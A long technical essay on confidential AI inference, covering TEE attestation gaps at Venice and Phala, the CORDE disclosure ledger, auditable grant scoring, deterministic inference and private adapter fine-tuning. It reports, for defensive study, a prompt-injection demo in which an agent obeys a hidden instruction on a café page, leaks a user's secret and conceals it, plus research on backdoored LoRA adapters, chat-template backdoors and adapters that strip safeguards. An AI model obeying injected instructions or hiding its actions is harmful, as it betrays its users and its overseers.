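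Finally, the attestations did not cover the weights or the GPU node's serving software, which could log every prompt. Juraj Bednar treats the weights as a matter of correctness, since a substituted model gives worse answers but does not leak prompts. That is broadly right for a model that only returns text to the user. The dashboard lists one such substitution in May, when a client's check found NEAR AI's service answering with a Qwen model although the client had asked for DeepSeek.

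None of this shows that anyone read a prompt. Bednar thinks that settling the SSH question and making the gateway strict would make the route "genuinely hard to break". That seems optimistic while the GPU node's software is unmeasured, because a strict gateway would still forward prompts to a genuine TEE even if its software logged them.

### What Venice and Phala tell their users

When the partnership began in March 2026, Phala (2026) wrote that neither Venice nor Phala's node operators could see prompts in TEE or E2EE mode. Venice's *TEE & E2EE Models* contradicts this for TEE mode, stating that TEE-only requests reach Venice's API in plain text. It recommends E2EE for users who want Venice to relay only encrypted prompts. Bednar agrees that Venice cannot read prompts in E2EE mode, but says Phala could if it had installed an SSH key or if the GPU node kept logs.

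Even in E2EE mode, the protection depends on the user's software. The example code in Venice's guide requests an attestation from Venice's server, checks that the server has marked it as verified, and encrypts the prompt to the key supplied with it. A client that copied this code would accept any key Venice supplied, including one that Venice had made itself. Venice warns developers not to rely on its server's check in production. It tells them to examine the Intel evidence and compare the measurements with expected values, but the guide doesn't list any, so the user has no approved list to compare them with.

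The guide also rightly tells clients to reject a TEE in debug mode, but this check would not catch the problem Bednar found. Debug mode is a hardware setting that lets the host inspect the TEE's memory. A VM can have debug mode switched off and still run a development operating system that accepts remote logins.

Phala's *Compliance and Open Source* advises auditors to examine where production images come from and whether the gateway fails closed. Phala's documentation doesn't make the first task easy, because the fields for the image's digest and origin are empty in a sample attestation report.

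Phala had tightened its rules by November 2026, when its *Trust Boundary* described a policy under which the gateway at its main address refuses to forward a request to any machine it cannot verify. This would fix the forwarding problem if Venice's traffic now goes through that address, but neither company's documentation confirms that it does. Phala also does not link the change to Bednar's findings. The policy still leaves the last hop partly unmeasured. Phala cautions that attesting the gateway does not attest every model server, GPU link or set of weights behind it, and its list of claims describes the origin of the weights as "not generally proven".

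### Is Claude Opus 4.8 running in a TEE?

An attested gateway can also forward prompts to a model that doesn't run in a TEE. The user's check of the gateway still succeeds, but the company running the model can read the prompt as it could on any ordinary service.

According to Phala's *Attested Routing*, in July 2026 the company's gateway could by default send a request to an unattested provider, unless the request required an attested one. Phala's *Channel Binding* says that for models from unattested providers, the gateway could use an ordinary encrypted connection and record the verification as failed.

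A customer could prevent this by adding a setting to the request. The gateway then returned an error instead of forwarding the prompt if no attested machine was available. It also rejected mistyped values for the setting, which is sensible because a typo might otherwise silently remove the protection. Phala gives Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of a model that always fails this check.

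Phala added Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. Its *Anthropic* page for the model shows the label "Intel TDX", names Phala as the provider, and lists further models as "other private inference routes". The label probably described Phala's gateway, though a customer could easily conclude that Claude itself was running in protected hardware. Intel TDX protects CPUs, and Phala's *GLM 5.1* page labels an openly published model "GPU TEE" instead. Anthropic also keeps its weights secret, so Phala could not run Claude on its own machines without Anthropic's agreement.

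Opus 4.8 was therefore probably an unattested model behind an attested gateway, at least in the summer of 2026. This is an inference from the treatment of Sonnet 4.5 in Phala's routing guide, which does not mention Opus 4.8.

The position became less clear in the autumn. In October, Phala promised an "attested upstream" on its *Anthropic* page for the older Claude Opus 4.5, and by November its stricter policy covered every model at its main address. But Phala explains that some of its checks cover the machine running the model, while others stop at a router or broker. A broker could run in a TEE and still pass prompts to an ordinary Claude service. A customer can investigate by fetching the receipt for an answer and reading the evidence for the session it names. That evidence needs to cover a "model instance", not just a router.

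Such a gateway has honest uses. *Portcullis*, by Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, describes one that replaces sensitive details in a prompt before sending it to an outside model, then restores them in the answer. The user can verify the code that makes the replacements. The outside company still reads the rest of the prompt, so the service should not describe the model as private.

### CORDE: a record before every disclosure

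A useful AI service has to let some data leave its TEE. An AI agent must send a query to search the web, and engineers need data from inside the TEE to repair some faults. In November 2026, Shiina and colleagues at the company Acompany published CORDE, a prototype that releases data under a rule they call "confine or declare". Anything derived from a user's data stays inside the TEE unless the service has first recorded its exact content, its recipient and a reason in a log that the user can read.

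A web search works like this:

1. The software wraps the user's prompt in a data type that carries the user's identity. Code can work on the text only inside marked blocks, and everything that comes out of a block gets the same wrapper.
2. When the model asks for a search, the code sends the query, recipient and reason to a ledger, which runs in a separate TEE.
3. The ledger adds the record to its permanent history and sends a confirmation. Without one, the query stays inside.
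4. The code can now send the query once, and only to the recipient in the record.
5. The search results come back wrapped as that user's data, so sending any part of them elsewhere requires another record.

A function inside a marked block could try to write the prompt to a file. To prevent this, a checking program examines the code before deployment, follows its calls into outside libraries, and rejects any unauthorised write. The prototype's marked blocks contain 184 lines, but the checker examined 41,622 statements, including those in the libraries the blocks call. The check took less than eight minutes.

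The ledger numbers each user's records in order. When users ask for their records, it signs the latest number together with a fresh nonce, so they can detect a missing record or an outdated copy. A dishonest provider might run two ledgers and show users the empty one. To rule this out, users get the ledger's public key from the attested service before sending any data, and later check that the records carry a signature linked to that key.

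### A leak, and an investigation inside the TEE

In a demonstration with invented data, a user gave the agent a reference number and asked it not to share the number, then asked for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a hidden instruction to send the number to another address and not to mention doing so. The agent sent the number and told the user only the opening hours.

CORDE did not prevent this leak, and isn't meant to, but the user could find the secret in the record of the outgoing request. The stated reason, "execute the model-selected external tool", would fit every request the agent made. The exact content revealed the leak, so a log of reasons alone would have been almost useless here.

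The user reported the strange address to the provider without revealing the secret. A second AI agent, running inside the TEE, read the saved conversation and wrote a short report that correctly blamed the web page. The service recorded the report in the ledger before the provider received it.

The report left out the secret because the provider had told the agent to leave it out. No filter enforced this instruction. If the agent had made a mistake, the provider would have received the secret and the user would have found out afterwards.

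### What users of CORDE still have to trust

CORDE relies on the TEE hardware, a login system that prevents the provider from impersonating users, and somebody having reviewed the code. The checker does not examine vLLM or the code that connects to it, so users must trust both not to send data out on their own. The analysis also excludes crash dumps, and an operator should switch them off. The prototype does cover the weights, because its attested image contains their digests and the loader checks the files against those digests.

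Shiina and colleagues also assume that the provider won't do anything that would lose its users' trust if they noticed, such as recording a block of encrypted data that only the provider can read. The user would see that something had left, but not what it was. The assumption is reasonable for a company with a reputation to protect, as long as somebody reads the records. In Shiina and colleagues' tests, the agent made more than 18 outside requests per task, and few people will read that many entries for every task. Software could read them for the user and flag unfamiliar recipients.

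### What the records cost in time

AppWorld is a set of tasks in which an agent uses imitation versions of services such as Amazon and Spotify. Shiina and colleagues ran 723 of the tasks with the model Qwen3-32B on an NVIDIA H100 GPU, once with CORDE and once without.

average time without CORDE: 153.66 s

average time with CORDE: 154.34 s

increase: 0.68 ÷ 153.66 ≈ 0.44%

Each record took about 43 milliseconds, and the records for a whole task took 0.8 seconds. The percentage overhead is small partly because the model was slow. If a faster system finished the same task in ten seconds, the records would add about 8% to that time, still tolerable for most purposes. The agent completed only 13% of the tasks, both with and without CORDE, and its requests and answers matched in every pair of runs.

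A ledger running on three machines handled 877 records a second, enough for roughly 7,300 such tasks at once. A larger service could give each group of customers its own ledger.

### Diagnosing faults under three policies

An operator could keep no request logs, keep logs with the request text filtered out, or, as in CORDE, disclose that text only after declaring the disclosure. The differences between these options become apparent when something breaks.

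| Fault | No logs | Filtered logs | Declared disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very long prompts crash the server | The operator sees restarts but no cause | Token counts point to the cause | An investigation can find the cause if the prompt was saved before the crash |
| A rare character garbles the answer | The operator depends on a user to report it and share the prompt | The operator may see more errors but not the character | An agent inside the TEE can find the character and report it |
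| One user's request corrupts another's answer | The operator hears of two unrelated complaints | Timestamps may show that the requests ran together | CORDE keeps users' data apart, so each investigation sees half of the problem |

Keeping no logs is the easiest policy to verify, because a reviewer only has to confirm that nothing leaves. Part of the burden falls on users, who must either live with a fault or send the operator the prompt that triggered it.

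Most privacy-minded services filter their logs. Phala's *Receipts and Sessions* describes receipts that contain hashes and check results instead of prompts. Venice says it doesn't log the content of prompts or answers, but it may process token counts, timestamps, account identifiers and IP addresses, which can reveal a good deal about a person. Hashes can also expose a short text, because anyone who guesses it exactly can hash the guess and compare the two. A filter that permits only a short list of numbers and error codes is much safer than one that tries to remove sensitive text, because a removal filter will eventually miss something.

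With declared disclosure, the operator can learn about the content, but more slowly and not in secret. It cannot search old requests for patterns without leaving a record that each user can see. If it relies on an AI agent's report, it may be unable to check the report against the original text. The service also has to keep encrypted conversations for possible investigation, so a later break-in to its TEE could expose more than if it kept nothing.

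Most services could sensibly use filtered logs for daily monitoring and declared disclosure for the few faults that require the text. CORDE's rule is stricter and would require a separate record even for a token count, because the count is derived from the prompt. Relaxing the rule for a few fixed numbers seems reasonable if the list of permitted fields is part of the measured code, so that an engineer cannot quietly add the prompt to it during an outage.

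## An attested grant evaluator: prompts, chat templates and sampling settings

The logging settings on Venice's route affected who could read a prompt. Other settings change the model's answer, even when the weights and their digest stay the same. Those settings matter to a public agency that uses a model to help score grant applications, because a rejected applicant may ask whether the agency treated everyone alike.

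Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, tested six openly published models on 2,267 UK applications. In one funding call, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave applications an average of 4.82 out of 6 with a long system prompt (the standing instructions) and 4.41 with a short one. This 0.41 gap is about as large as the usual spread in the model's scores between applications. If the agency had used the long prompt for only half of the applications, that half would have had a large, undeserved advantage.

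### What changes an answer when the weights do not

The chat template is a small program that formats messages for the model on every request. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that altering the template can change a model's answers without changing its weights.

Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments* lists several launch options with similar power. One makes the server round the weights to fewer bits as it loads them, and another caps the combined length of prompt and answer. If an application is too long and the agency's software cuts off the end, the model may never see the methods section. A limit on output length can stop the model before it gives its final score. Some models also have their own settings, such as the adjustable reasoning effort described in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

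The combined effect of these settings on a model's score can be large. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave 12 models the same 3,679 multiple-choice questions under 26 ordinary test set-ups. One model's score ranged from 31% to 89%. The biggest factor was whether the software read the answer the model wrote or picked the option to which the model assigned the highest probability. So the code that turns the model's output into a score also needs approval.

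Temperature and the random seed affect how the server picks each token (a word or part of a word). The model gives every candidate token a score, and the server converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose the candidates are "strong", with a score of 2, and "weak", with a score of 1. At temperature T:

probability of "strong" = e^(2/T) ÷ (e^(2/T) + e^(1/T))

T = 0.5: 0.88

T = 1: 0.73

T = 2: 0.62

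Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token more likely, and at zero the server always picks it. Above zero, the server draws a random number determined by the seed. Suppose the draw is 0.80 and the server picks "strong" whenever the draw is below that token's probability. The evaluator then rates the applicant's work "strong" at temperature 0.5 and "weak" at temperature 1.

Even an irrelevant edit to the prompt can change the outputs. *Jagged Judges* (2026) added 64 random characters to a system prompt, told the model to ignore them, and found that the outputs varied about as much as they would at a temperature of 0.5. An agency that puts a reference number in each prompt may be unintentionally adding some randomness.

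It can also be hard to tell which settings are in effect. According to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server*, the server takes some sampling settings by default from a file in the model's repository. A launch option can override that file, and individual requests can set their own values. Approving the launch command is therefore not enough to establish what temperature a particular run used.

### A design for auditable grant evaluation

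*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, April 2026) proposes running the evaluator in a TEE. The paper presents a design, without a prototype or tests. The agency keeps the model and the scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to the model. A human panel sees the model's scores and makes the final decision.

The process has five steps:

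1. When the agency adopts its policy, it signs a manifest containing the hashes of the approved model, rubric, prompt template and serving software. It places the manifest in a public transparency log.
2. When an application arrives, the agency's software hashes the original file. It then removes hidden text and other invisible content, notes anything that looks like an instruction to the model, and hashes the cleaned text.
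3. The TEE starts, and the chip measures the serving software, the weights or a pointer to them, the rubric, the prompt template and "security-critical configuration". An independent verifier compares the measurement with the manifest.
4. Software in the TEE joins the system prompt, the rubric and the cleaned application, hashes the whole input and runs the model.
5. The TEE signs a bundle containing the hashes of the original file, the cleaned text, the full input and the output, along with the measurement, the attestation, a timestamp and the output itself.

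The TEE creates its signing key for that session and the attestation covers the key, so the signature ties the result to one launch with one approved model and prompt. *KNOX* (2026) describes a similar link, with one hash of the weights per run and a hash of every input and output. A signature from an ordinary server would prove much less. *AEX* (2026), which adds signed records to existing AI services, cautions that its records neither show which weights ran nor rule out a hidden prompt.

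With the bundle, an auditor can confirm that the approved configuration was loaded, that the original file matches the one the agency holds, and that nobody has altered the output. Applicants normally receive only a score report, and they appeal through the auditor. If the agency also gave them the bundle, they could hash their own file and check the result against it. The weights, the rubric, the prompt and the model's intermediate reasoning stay secret.

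Cleaning is the weakest step because it happens outside the TEE. An employee could delete a paragraph from the cleaned text and log the hash of the altered version, and the hash of the original file would still match. To catch this, the auditor has to repeat the cleaning on the original file. It would be better to do the cleaning inside the TEE.

The design also never mentions temperature or seed. They might count as "security-critical configuration", but the manifest has no entry for them. If the temperature is above zero, an official could run a favoured application twenty times and submit only the best bundle to the log. Each bundle would be genuine, so the measured code should number its runs and the auditor should ask for all of them.

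Bicakci acknowledges a conflict of interest if the agency maintains its own manifest, and would prefer an independent body to do it. Bicakci also makes clear that attestation doesn't show that a model judges well. The evidence that models do judge well is modest. In the UK tests, the best model's rankings had an average correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Sandström (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, found an average of 0.22 across several models on Swedish fellowship applications from 1994.

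Thelwall and colleagues generally got their best results by averaging ten scores from ten differently worded prompts. An agency that copied this method would need to approve all ten prompts and the averaging rule, because otherwise an official could drop the lowest scores.

### What to fix and what to leave open

For an ordinary chat service, a sensible division might be:

| Setting | Treatment | Reason |
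|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Fix exactly | It defines the task, and small edits can change the results |
| Chat template | Fix exactly | It is code; the server should also refuse templates sent with a request |
| Number format and rounding | Fix exactly | The server can alter the weights after they have passed a hash check |
| Context length | Allow a range, with a minimum | Too little room could cut off part of the input |
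| Output limit | Allow a range, with a minimum | The answer needs room to finish, while an upper limit controls cost |
| Temperature | Allow a range, such as 0 to 1 | Tasks differ, but high values make unlikely words common |
| Reasoning effort | User chooses | The user decides whether a more careful answer is worth the wait |
| Seed | User chooses | Nobody can tell in advance which seed is better, and a known seed helps to repeat an answer |

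Measured code should reject values outside the permitted range and record the values it uses. vLLM already rejects chat templates from users by default, but a launch option can change that, so the approver has to check that option.

This division assumes that the person who chooses a setting is also the one affected by the answer. In grant evaluation, the agency's choices affect the applicant, so temperature, reasoning effort and seed should all be fixed before the call opens. The seed needs particular care because *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) found that with certain seeds, small models could match or beat larger ones on some tests. To stop officials from trying several seeds, the measured code could calculate each seed from the hash of the application.

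### Committing to a secret prompt

The agency can commit to a prompt without revealing it by publishing the prompt's hash before it sees any applications. Later, it shows the prompt to an auditor, who hashes it and compares the result with the published hash. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes the same procedure for showing a regulator what a company had committed to.

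A plain hash is open to the same guessing as the hashes in Phala's receipts, and funders make the guessing easier when they publish their criteria. The prompts in the UK study came from the funder's own website. A plain hash would also let anybody confirm that a leaked copy was genuine. The usual remedy is a salt, a long random number that the agency keeps secret until it reveals the prompt:

commitment = hash(salt ‖ prompt)

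Bicakci's design doesn't mention a salt, but adding one would be easy.

Until somebody reads the prompt, outsiders know only that the agency chose it in advance and used the same text for everyone. The prompt could still contain an instruction to favour famous universities. The agency could also publish several manifests and decide later which one to use, so each funding call should have exactly one. The commitment covers a template, so the auditor also needs to check what the software inserted into it for each application. An auditor who can see the whole input can do this by comparing it with the hash of the full input.

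### EigenAI: the same output every time

Fixing the temperature and seed doesn't guarantee the same answer twice. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that a Qwen model, given the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

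The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

On a busy server, the batch size keeps changing, which affects the order in which the GPU adds numbers. The effect is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores, it can change which one the model picks. Everything after that token may then differ. In one test using GPU routines that keep the order fixed whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

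EigenAI, a service from the company Eigen Labs, makes this kind of repeatability its main goal. Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026), in *EigenAI*, require each request to fix:

- the model and the container with the serving code;
- the type of GPU;
- the versions of the GPU driver and its supporting software;
- the rules for choosing tokens, and the seed;
- optionally, a hash covering any outside documents the prompt refers to.

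The machines also need error-correcting memory, because faulty memory had caused mismatches during testing.

EigenCloud's *Deterministic Inference Is Here* announced that the service is running. In the tests, two machines with NVIDIA H100 GPUs ran 1,000 prompts, and the hashes matched in all 10,000 runs. They also matched when the batch size varied by 20%. No hashes matched between an H100 and the older A100. The hashes covered the token scores as well as the text, so a difference in a score's seventh decimal place was enough to prevent a match, and some of the texts may still have been identical.

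Alves and colleagues report that repeatability made the model only 1.8% slower. They compared their own routines with NVIDIA's standard ones on batches of eight requests, so a busy service could slow down more. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 when its output had to be repeatable. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 11 requests together on SGLang, another serving program. When one of the 11 needed a repeatable answer, output for the whole group fell from 931 tokens a second to 415.

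LLM-42 generates tokens at full speed, then rechecks them in fixed-size groups only for the requests that need it, which avoids slowing down every request. If a token differs, the server goes back to that point and resumes from there. For more than half of the requests, the server never had to go back.

vLLM has a repeatable mode too, which vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes as a beta feature. An environment variable switches it on, so an operator who promises repeatable answers should include that variable in the measured configuration.

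### Proof of configuration and proof by repetition

In EigenAI, the operator publishes an encrypted record of the request and the answer, and the answer stands unless somebody challenges it in time. If somebody does, a group of verifiers decrypts the record inside TEEs and reruns the request. The operator loses money it has deposited unless at least two-thirds of them get exactly the same bytes. This process doesn't depend on attesting the machine that produced the original answer.

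Alves and colleagues also state that the operator never sees the prompt in plain text. This is hard to reconcile with the operator running the model on that prompt, unless the operator also uses a TEE, which the design leaves optional. Repeating a calculation to confirm that the answer was right can't show that the first machine kept the prompt private.

By contrast, attestation can show which configuration ran and keep the operator out, but a second run may still give a different answer. If the grant evaluator ran at temperature 0.7 with no recorded seed, an appeal board could confirm that the approved model had produced the score but would have no way to reproduce it.

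To repeat a run, the auditor also needs the weights, the prompt and the application. These are all confidential here, so the auditor would have to repeat the run inside a TEE. The agency would need to keep the same type of GPU and the same driver until the last appeal was over. By then the driver might have a known security hole, and a key service that follows good practice would not release the weights to a machine running it. The service could reasonably make an exception for an isolated machine used only for appeals.

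A board might accept a rerun that gives the same score even if the text differs. In a small check of an AI judge for clinical notes, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that the wording changed between repeated calls but the verdict stayed the same in all four probes. Four probes are too few to rely on, especially for an application close to the funding line. A grant agency probably has time to make its runs exactly repeatable anyway, because it has weeks to score a few thousand applications. It could process them one at a time, which removes the variation in batch size.

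## Workshop Labs' private fine-tuning: adapters, fine-tuned variants and retrieval documents

The grant agency uses one model for every applicant. Many commercial services instead give each customer a fine-tuned version, meaning one trained further on that customer's own examples. A service may also include documents in the model's input. The fine-tuned versions and documents can change while the machine is running, and the customer may want to keep them secret from the company that runs the machine.

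### What an adapter changes

The cheapest way to fine-tune a large model is to leave its weights alone and train a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to an original matrix W:

new W = W + s × B × A

Here s is a fixed scaling factor. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, B might have 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A the reverse:

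numbers in W: 4,096 × 4,096 ≈ 16.8 million

numbers in B and A together: 2 × 4,096 × 16 ≈ 131,000, or 0.8% as many

Red Hat (2026) puts a typical adapter at 1–2% of the model's size, so one copy of the base model can serve many customers. According to *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), companies deploy thousands of adapters on a shared base, and *InfiniLoRA* (2026) notes that requests in the same batch may each need a different adapter. In *Make Kimi K3 Yours*, the hosting company Fireworks AI announced a private preview of such a service for a model with about 2.8 trillion parameters.

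In vLLM, a client selects an adapter by giving the adapter's name in place of the model's. The server can load adapters at start-up, or while running if an environment variable permits it. The vLLM project warns developers against the second option in production unless the environment is isolated and fully trusted. NVIDIA's Dynamo software also loads and unloads adapters without a restart and, according to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*, can fetch them from cloud storage. So an approver who has checked only the base model does not know which weights the service will use to answer a user.

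Fine-tuning can also change every weight in the model. Fireworks AI sells this as full-parameter training, for changes in behaviour that it says adapters cannot achieve. The result is a complete new model with its own digest, and someone has to approve it like any other model.

### How much harm a small adapter can do

An adapter's size is a poor guide to its effect. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters for a small Qwen model to flag malicious prompts. In one run, 25 tampered training examples were enough to make the adapter label every malicious prompt containing a secret phrase as safe. On ordinary prompts it was right 95.7% of the time, the same as an adapter trained on clean data. A larger, 7-billion-parameter Qwen model needed only 15 tampered examples.

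An adapter can also remove a model's safeguards. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters refused 98–99% of 99 prompts designed to get round its safeguards, but only 9–10% after the researchers merged in a malicious adapter. A Llama model in the same tests refused at most 2% before the attack, so there were few refusals to remove. An approver therefore needs to know how the base model behaves before attributing unsafe answers to the adapter.

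Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. According to the survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), training data with no openly harmful content can weaken them about as much as a deliberate attack. Reading the training data doesn't reliably prevent deliberate attacks either. *GradShield* (2026) cites work in which attackers disguised harmful examples well enough to evade standard checks. *Fool's Gold* (2026) cites another method that removed a model's safeguards using a single prompt and left the model as useful as before.

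A backdoored adapter can also put privacy at risk when the model can use tools. Red Hat used a consumer graphics card to reproduce a demonstration of such an adapter, with invented pharmaceutical data and a harmless stand-in for the tool that would send the data out. Juraj Bednar's view that a wrong model gives worse answers but does not leak prompts is therefore unsafe to apply to an AI agent that can send email or call other services.

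### Workshop Labs: training where the provider cannot look

Workshop Labs fine-tunes openly published models on its customers' sensitive data. The idea of doing this in a TEE is a few years old: Woodworth and Yao (2024), in *Confidential Neural Computing*, described a Google project to fine-tune and run personalised models in protected hardware. Workshop Labs built its system on Tinfoil Containers, a product that runs a company's own software in TEEs at Tinfoil. Tinfoil (2026) announced the product in March and described how Workshop Labs uses it. Together with the product's general rules, that account gives the following sequence:

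1. Workshop Labs packs its login system, training program and model server into containers. As with Tinfoil's own service, a configuration file lists their hashes and every release goes into the Sigstore log.
2. Tinfoil runs the containers in confidential VMs that have no remote login.
3. The customer's software checks the attestation against the log and sends the training data in encrypted form.
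4. The training program fine-tunes the model inside the TEE.
5. The server, also in a TEE, uses the resulting variant to answer the customer's requests.

A container can use up to eight GPUs. Tinfoil expects NVIDIA's Vera Rubin hardware to let one TEE span several machines, which would allow larger training runs.

The launch measurements cover the programs but cannot cover the fine-tuned variant, which does not exist when the training machine starts. The customer has to trust that an approved training program produced the variant and that an approved server loaded it. That trust is reasonable if the server's code accepts weights only from the training program, so a reviewer should confirm this first.

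The finished weights probably leave the TEE in encrypted form, although Tinfoil writes that they "never leave" it. A TEE loses its memory when the machine stops, and the customer will want the model again the next day. Whoever holds the decryption key then controls the variant, and Tinfoil does not name the key holder in its announcement.

The customer could hold the key and give it to each new server after checking the server's measurement. That would be the safest arrangement, but after every update the model would be unavailable until the customer approved the new server. Workshop Labs' co-founder Rudolf Laine says the company updates its servers often, so few customers would tolerate the delays for long. A key service could instead give the key to any server running a release that Workshop Labs had logged, but Workshop Labs could then log a release that copied out its customers' models.

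The log would make such a release public, but Tinfoil lets companies keep their source code private, so customers might not be able to tell what the new server did. Tinfoil's claim that the provider is "cryptographically locked out of the data" is therefore true only if someone other than Workshop Labs reviews each release, or if the customer controls the key.

### Trusted Model Environment: hashing the base and adapter together

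*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, by Vasisht Duddu and Xi He, describes a prototype that measures the fine-tuned variant itself. Several parties place private data in one TEE, and a model answers questions about the data without revealing the sensitive parts. The model is fine-tuned to leave those parts out of its answers, using an adapter with about 2.1% as many parameters as the base model.

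The adapter here is a safeguard, so leaving it out would be as bad as loading a malicious one. In one set of tests on the model Ministral-8B, hostile questions extracted private details word for word every time. With the adapter, they succeeded 18% of the time. Adding a second model that checked and rewrote the answers reduced this to 1%. Across the three models tested in that application, the protection lowered accuracy on general questions by 0.6 to 5.3 percentage points.

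At start-up, the prototype hashes the base model and adapter together, which took 58 to 65 seconds for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It reuses the resulting digest when it signs each answer together with the system prompt and private inputs.

When the hardware produced each of these signatures, measurement and attestation added only 0.07–0.13% to the running time. Duddu and He reduced this to 0.003–0.005% by having the hardware attest once to a signing key held inside the TEE. The TEE can also build a hash tree over a batch of answers and sign only the root. Each party then receives only the hashes it needs to check its own answer, and learns nothing about anyone else's.

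Hashing the base and adapter together suits a service with one adapter but would be wasteful for a service with many:

1,000 hashes of base plus adapter, at about 60 s each: 60,000 s ≈ 17 hours

1,000 hashes of adapters alone, at 2.1% of 60 s each: 1,260 s = 21 minutes

A service that uses adapters should hash the base model once, hash each adapter separately, and put both digests in the record for each answer. An auditor can then see which of the two has changed. The server also has to measure any adapter it loads later.

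### Four rules for 1,000 adapters

Suppose a service has one approved base model and 1,000 customers who each replace their adapter weekly. Measured code in the TEE examines each new adapter before loading it, and could apply any of four rules.

| Rule | What the approver maintains | Weekly work | What can get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| List every adapter's hash | 1,000 hashes | 1,000 additions and 1,000 removals | A harmful adapter that a reviewer failed to recognise |
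| Accept adapters from an approved signer | One key, or one for each customer | None, unless a key changes | Anything the key's holder signs, and old adapters with valid signatures |
| Accept adapters from an approved, attested training run | The training program's measurement | None, unless the program changes | Harm that comes from the training data |
| Accept adapters that pass a set test | The test and its pass mark | 1,000 test runs | Behaviour that the test does not trigger |

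The list of hashes would take up only 32 kilobytes, but reviewing the adapters would be harder. At 15 minutes per adapter, the approver would need 250 hours a week, or about six full-time staff, and reviewers could learn little from looking at a file of numbers. The service would probably let a program add the hashes, and that program's checks would then be the real approval rule.

If the provider signs every adapter with one key, anyone who steals it can approve adapters for all 1,000 customers, whereas if customers sign their own, a stolen key endangers only one of them. Signing also protects a finished adapter from tampering. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) describes how an attacker can add hidden behaviour to an existing adapter without its original training data. The signed statement should include a version number and an expiry date to stop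 the operator from reloading last month's adapter.

Approving the training run comes closest to Workshop Labs' arrangement. Phala sells a similar service, *Private Training*, and promises a signed manifest that links the code, the datasets and the finished model, with separate keys for each data owner. A serving TEE could check this manifest quickly. But the check would not have stopped Lelle's adapters, because the harm was in the training examples, and an uncompromised training program would have produced the same adapters with valid manifests. If someone finds a flaw in the training program, the approver has to withdraw approval, and the service may have to retrain up to 1,000 adapters before it can answer normally again.

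Tests measure behaviour, so they can catch harm from any source. Lelle tried a set of test phrases on clean and tampered adapters for the smaller Qwen model. The test separated them perfectly when it included phrases close to the secret one. Without such phrases, it caught 83–87% of the tampered adapters, with no false alarms. If ten of the 1,000 adapters were harmful, a test with that detection rate would miss one or two of them each week. Lelle also found a secret phrase that one of the test's two measures missed completely.

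Scanning the adapter's weights without running the model scored a perfect 1 on the smaller Qwen model but only 0.65 on the larger one, where guessing would score 0.5. A service that moves to a new base model therefore cannot assume that its old scan still works.

Some companies already have a step where such tests could run. Sail Research serves adapters that customers upload. It validates each adapter on every base model the adapter is meant for, and blocks requests if validation fails. Tinfoil evaluates models before it hosts them for its chat service. A private adapter needs a test that runs inside the TEE and reports only a pass or a fail, tied to the adapter's digest.

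An adapter that fails testing might be repairable. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) reports that its method weakened five kinds of hidden attack on three base models without being given the secret phrase. The repaired adapter is a new file with a new hash, so the service would have to test it again and, under a signing rule, obtain a new signature.

This service should probably combine two signatures with a test. The attested training program signs each adapter along with the digests of the base model and the dataset. The customer, who knows what is in the dataset, adds a second signature. A test in the TEE then checks for missing safeguards. The test matters most when the customer wants the safeguards gone, because both signatures would be valid and the people at risk might be outsiders. But a customer who fine-tunes a model to sort invoices might reasonably object to losing the service over one borderline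 result. The provider and customer should therefore agree in advance on the pass mark and how to appeal.

None of the four rules ensures that customers get their own adapters. Every check still succeeds if the server answers one customer with another's adapter, because both files are on the approved list. One company's private training data could then influence or appear in a competitor's answers. The measured code has to tie each login to one customer's adapter, and the record for each answer should include the adapter's digest so that the customer can confirm which adapter was used.

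### Documents that change every day

In retrieval, a search program finds documents for each question and the model reads them. These documents change far more often than adapters, and many belong to the data owner. A hospital, for example, may not want the model owner or the operator to see even the titles of its documents. The hospital is therefore the natural party to approve them, while the model owner or the service provider approves the code that searches them.

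Suppose a hospital's assistant reads the hospital's drug guidelines. On Tuesday the hospital halves a drug's maximum dose, and on Wednesday a doctor asks the assistant about that drug.

The hospital could approve a snapshot of the whole collection by building a hash tree over the documents and publishing the root. Duddu and He do this for their private database, whose contents stay secret. The TEE would detect any altered, added or missing document. But if the service still uses Monday's snapshot, every hash matches and the doctor gets the old dose. To prevent this, the hospital would have to approve a new root after every edit and withdraw the old one.

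With signed sources, the hospital signs each guideline separately, so the service can use the new version immediately. But Monday's version also has a valid signature, and the search program might return that one. A signature also doesn't protect against bad content from a genuine source. In the CORDE demonstration, the instruction to leak the user's reference number was on the café's own web page, so a signature from the café would not have helped.

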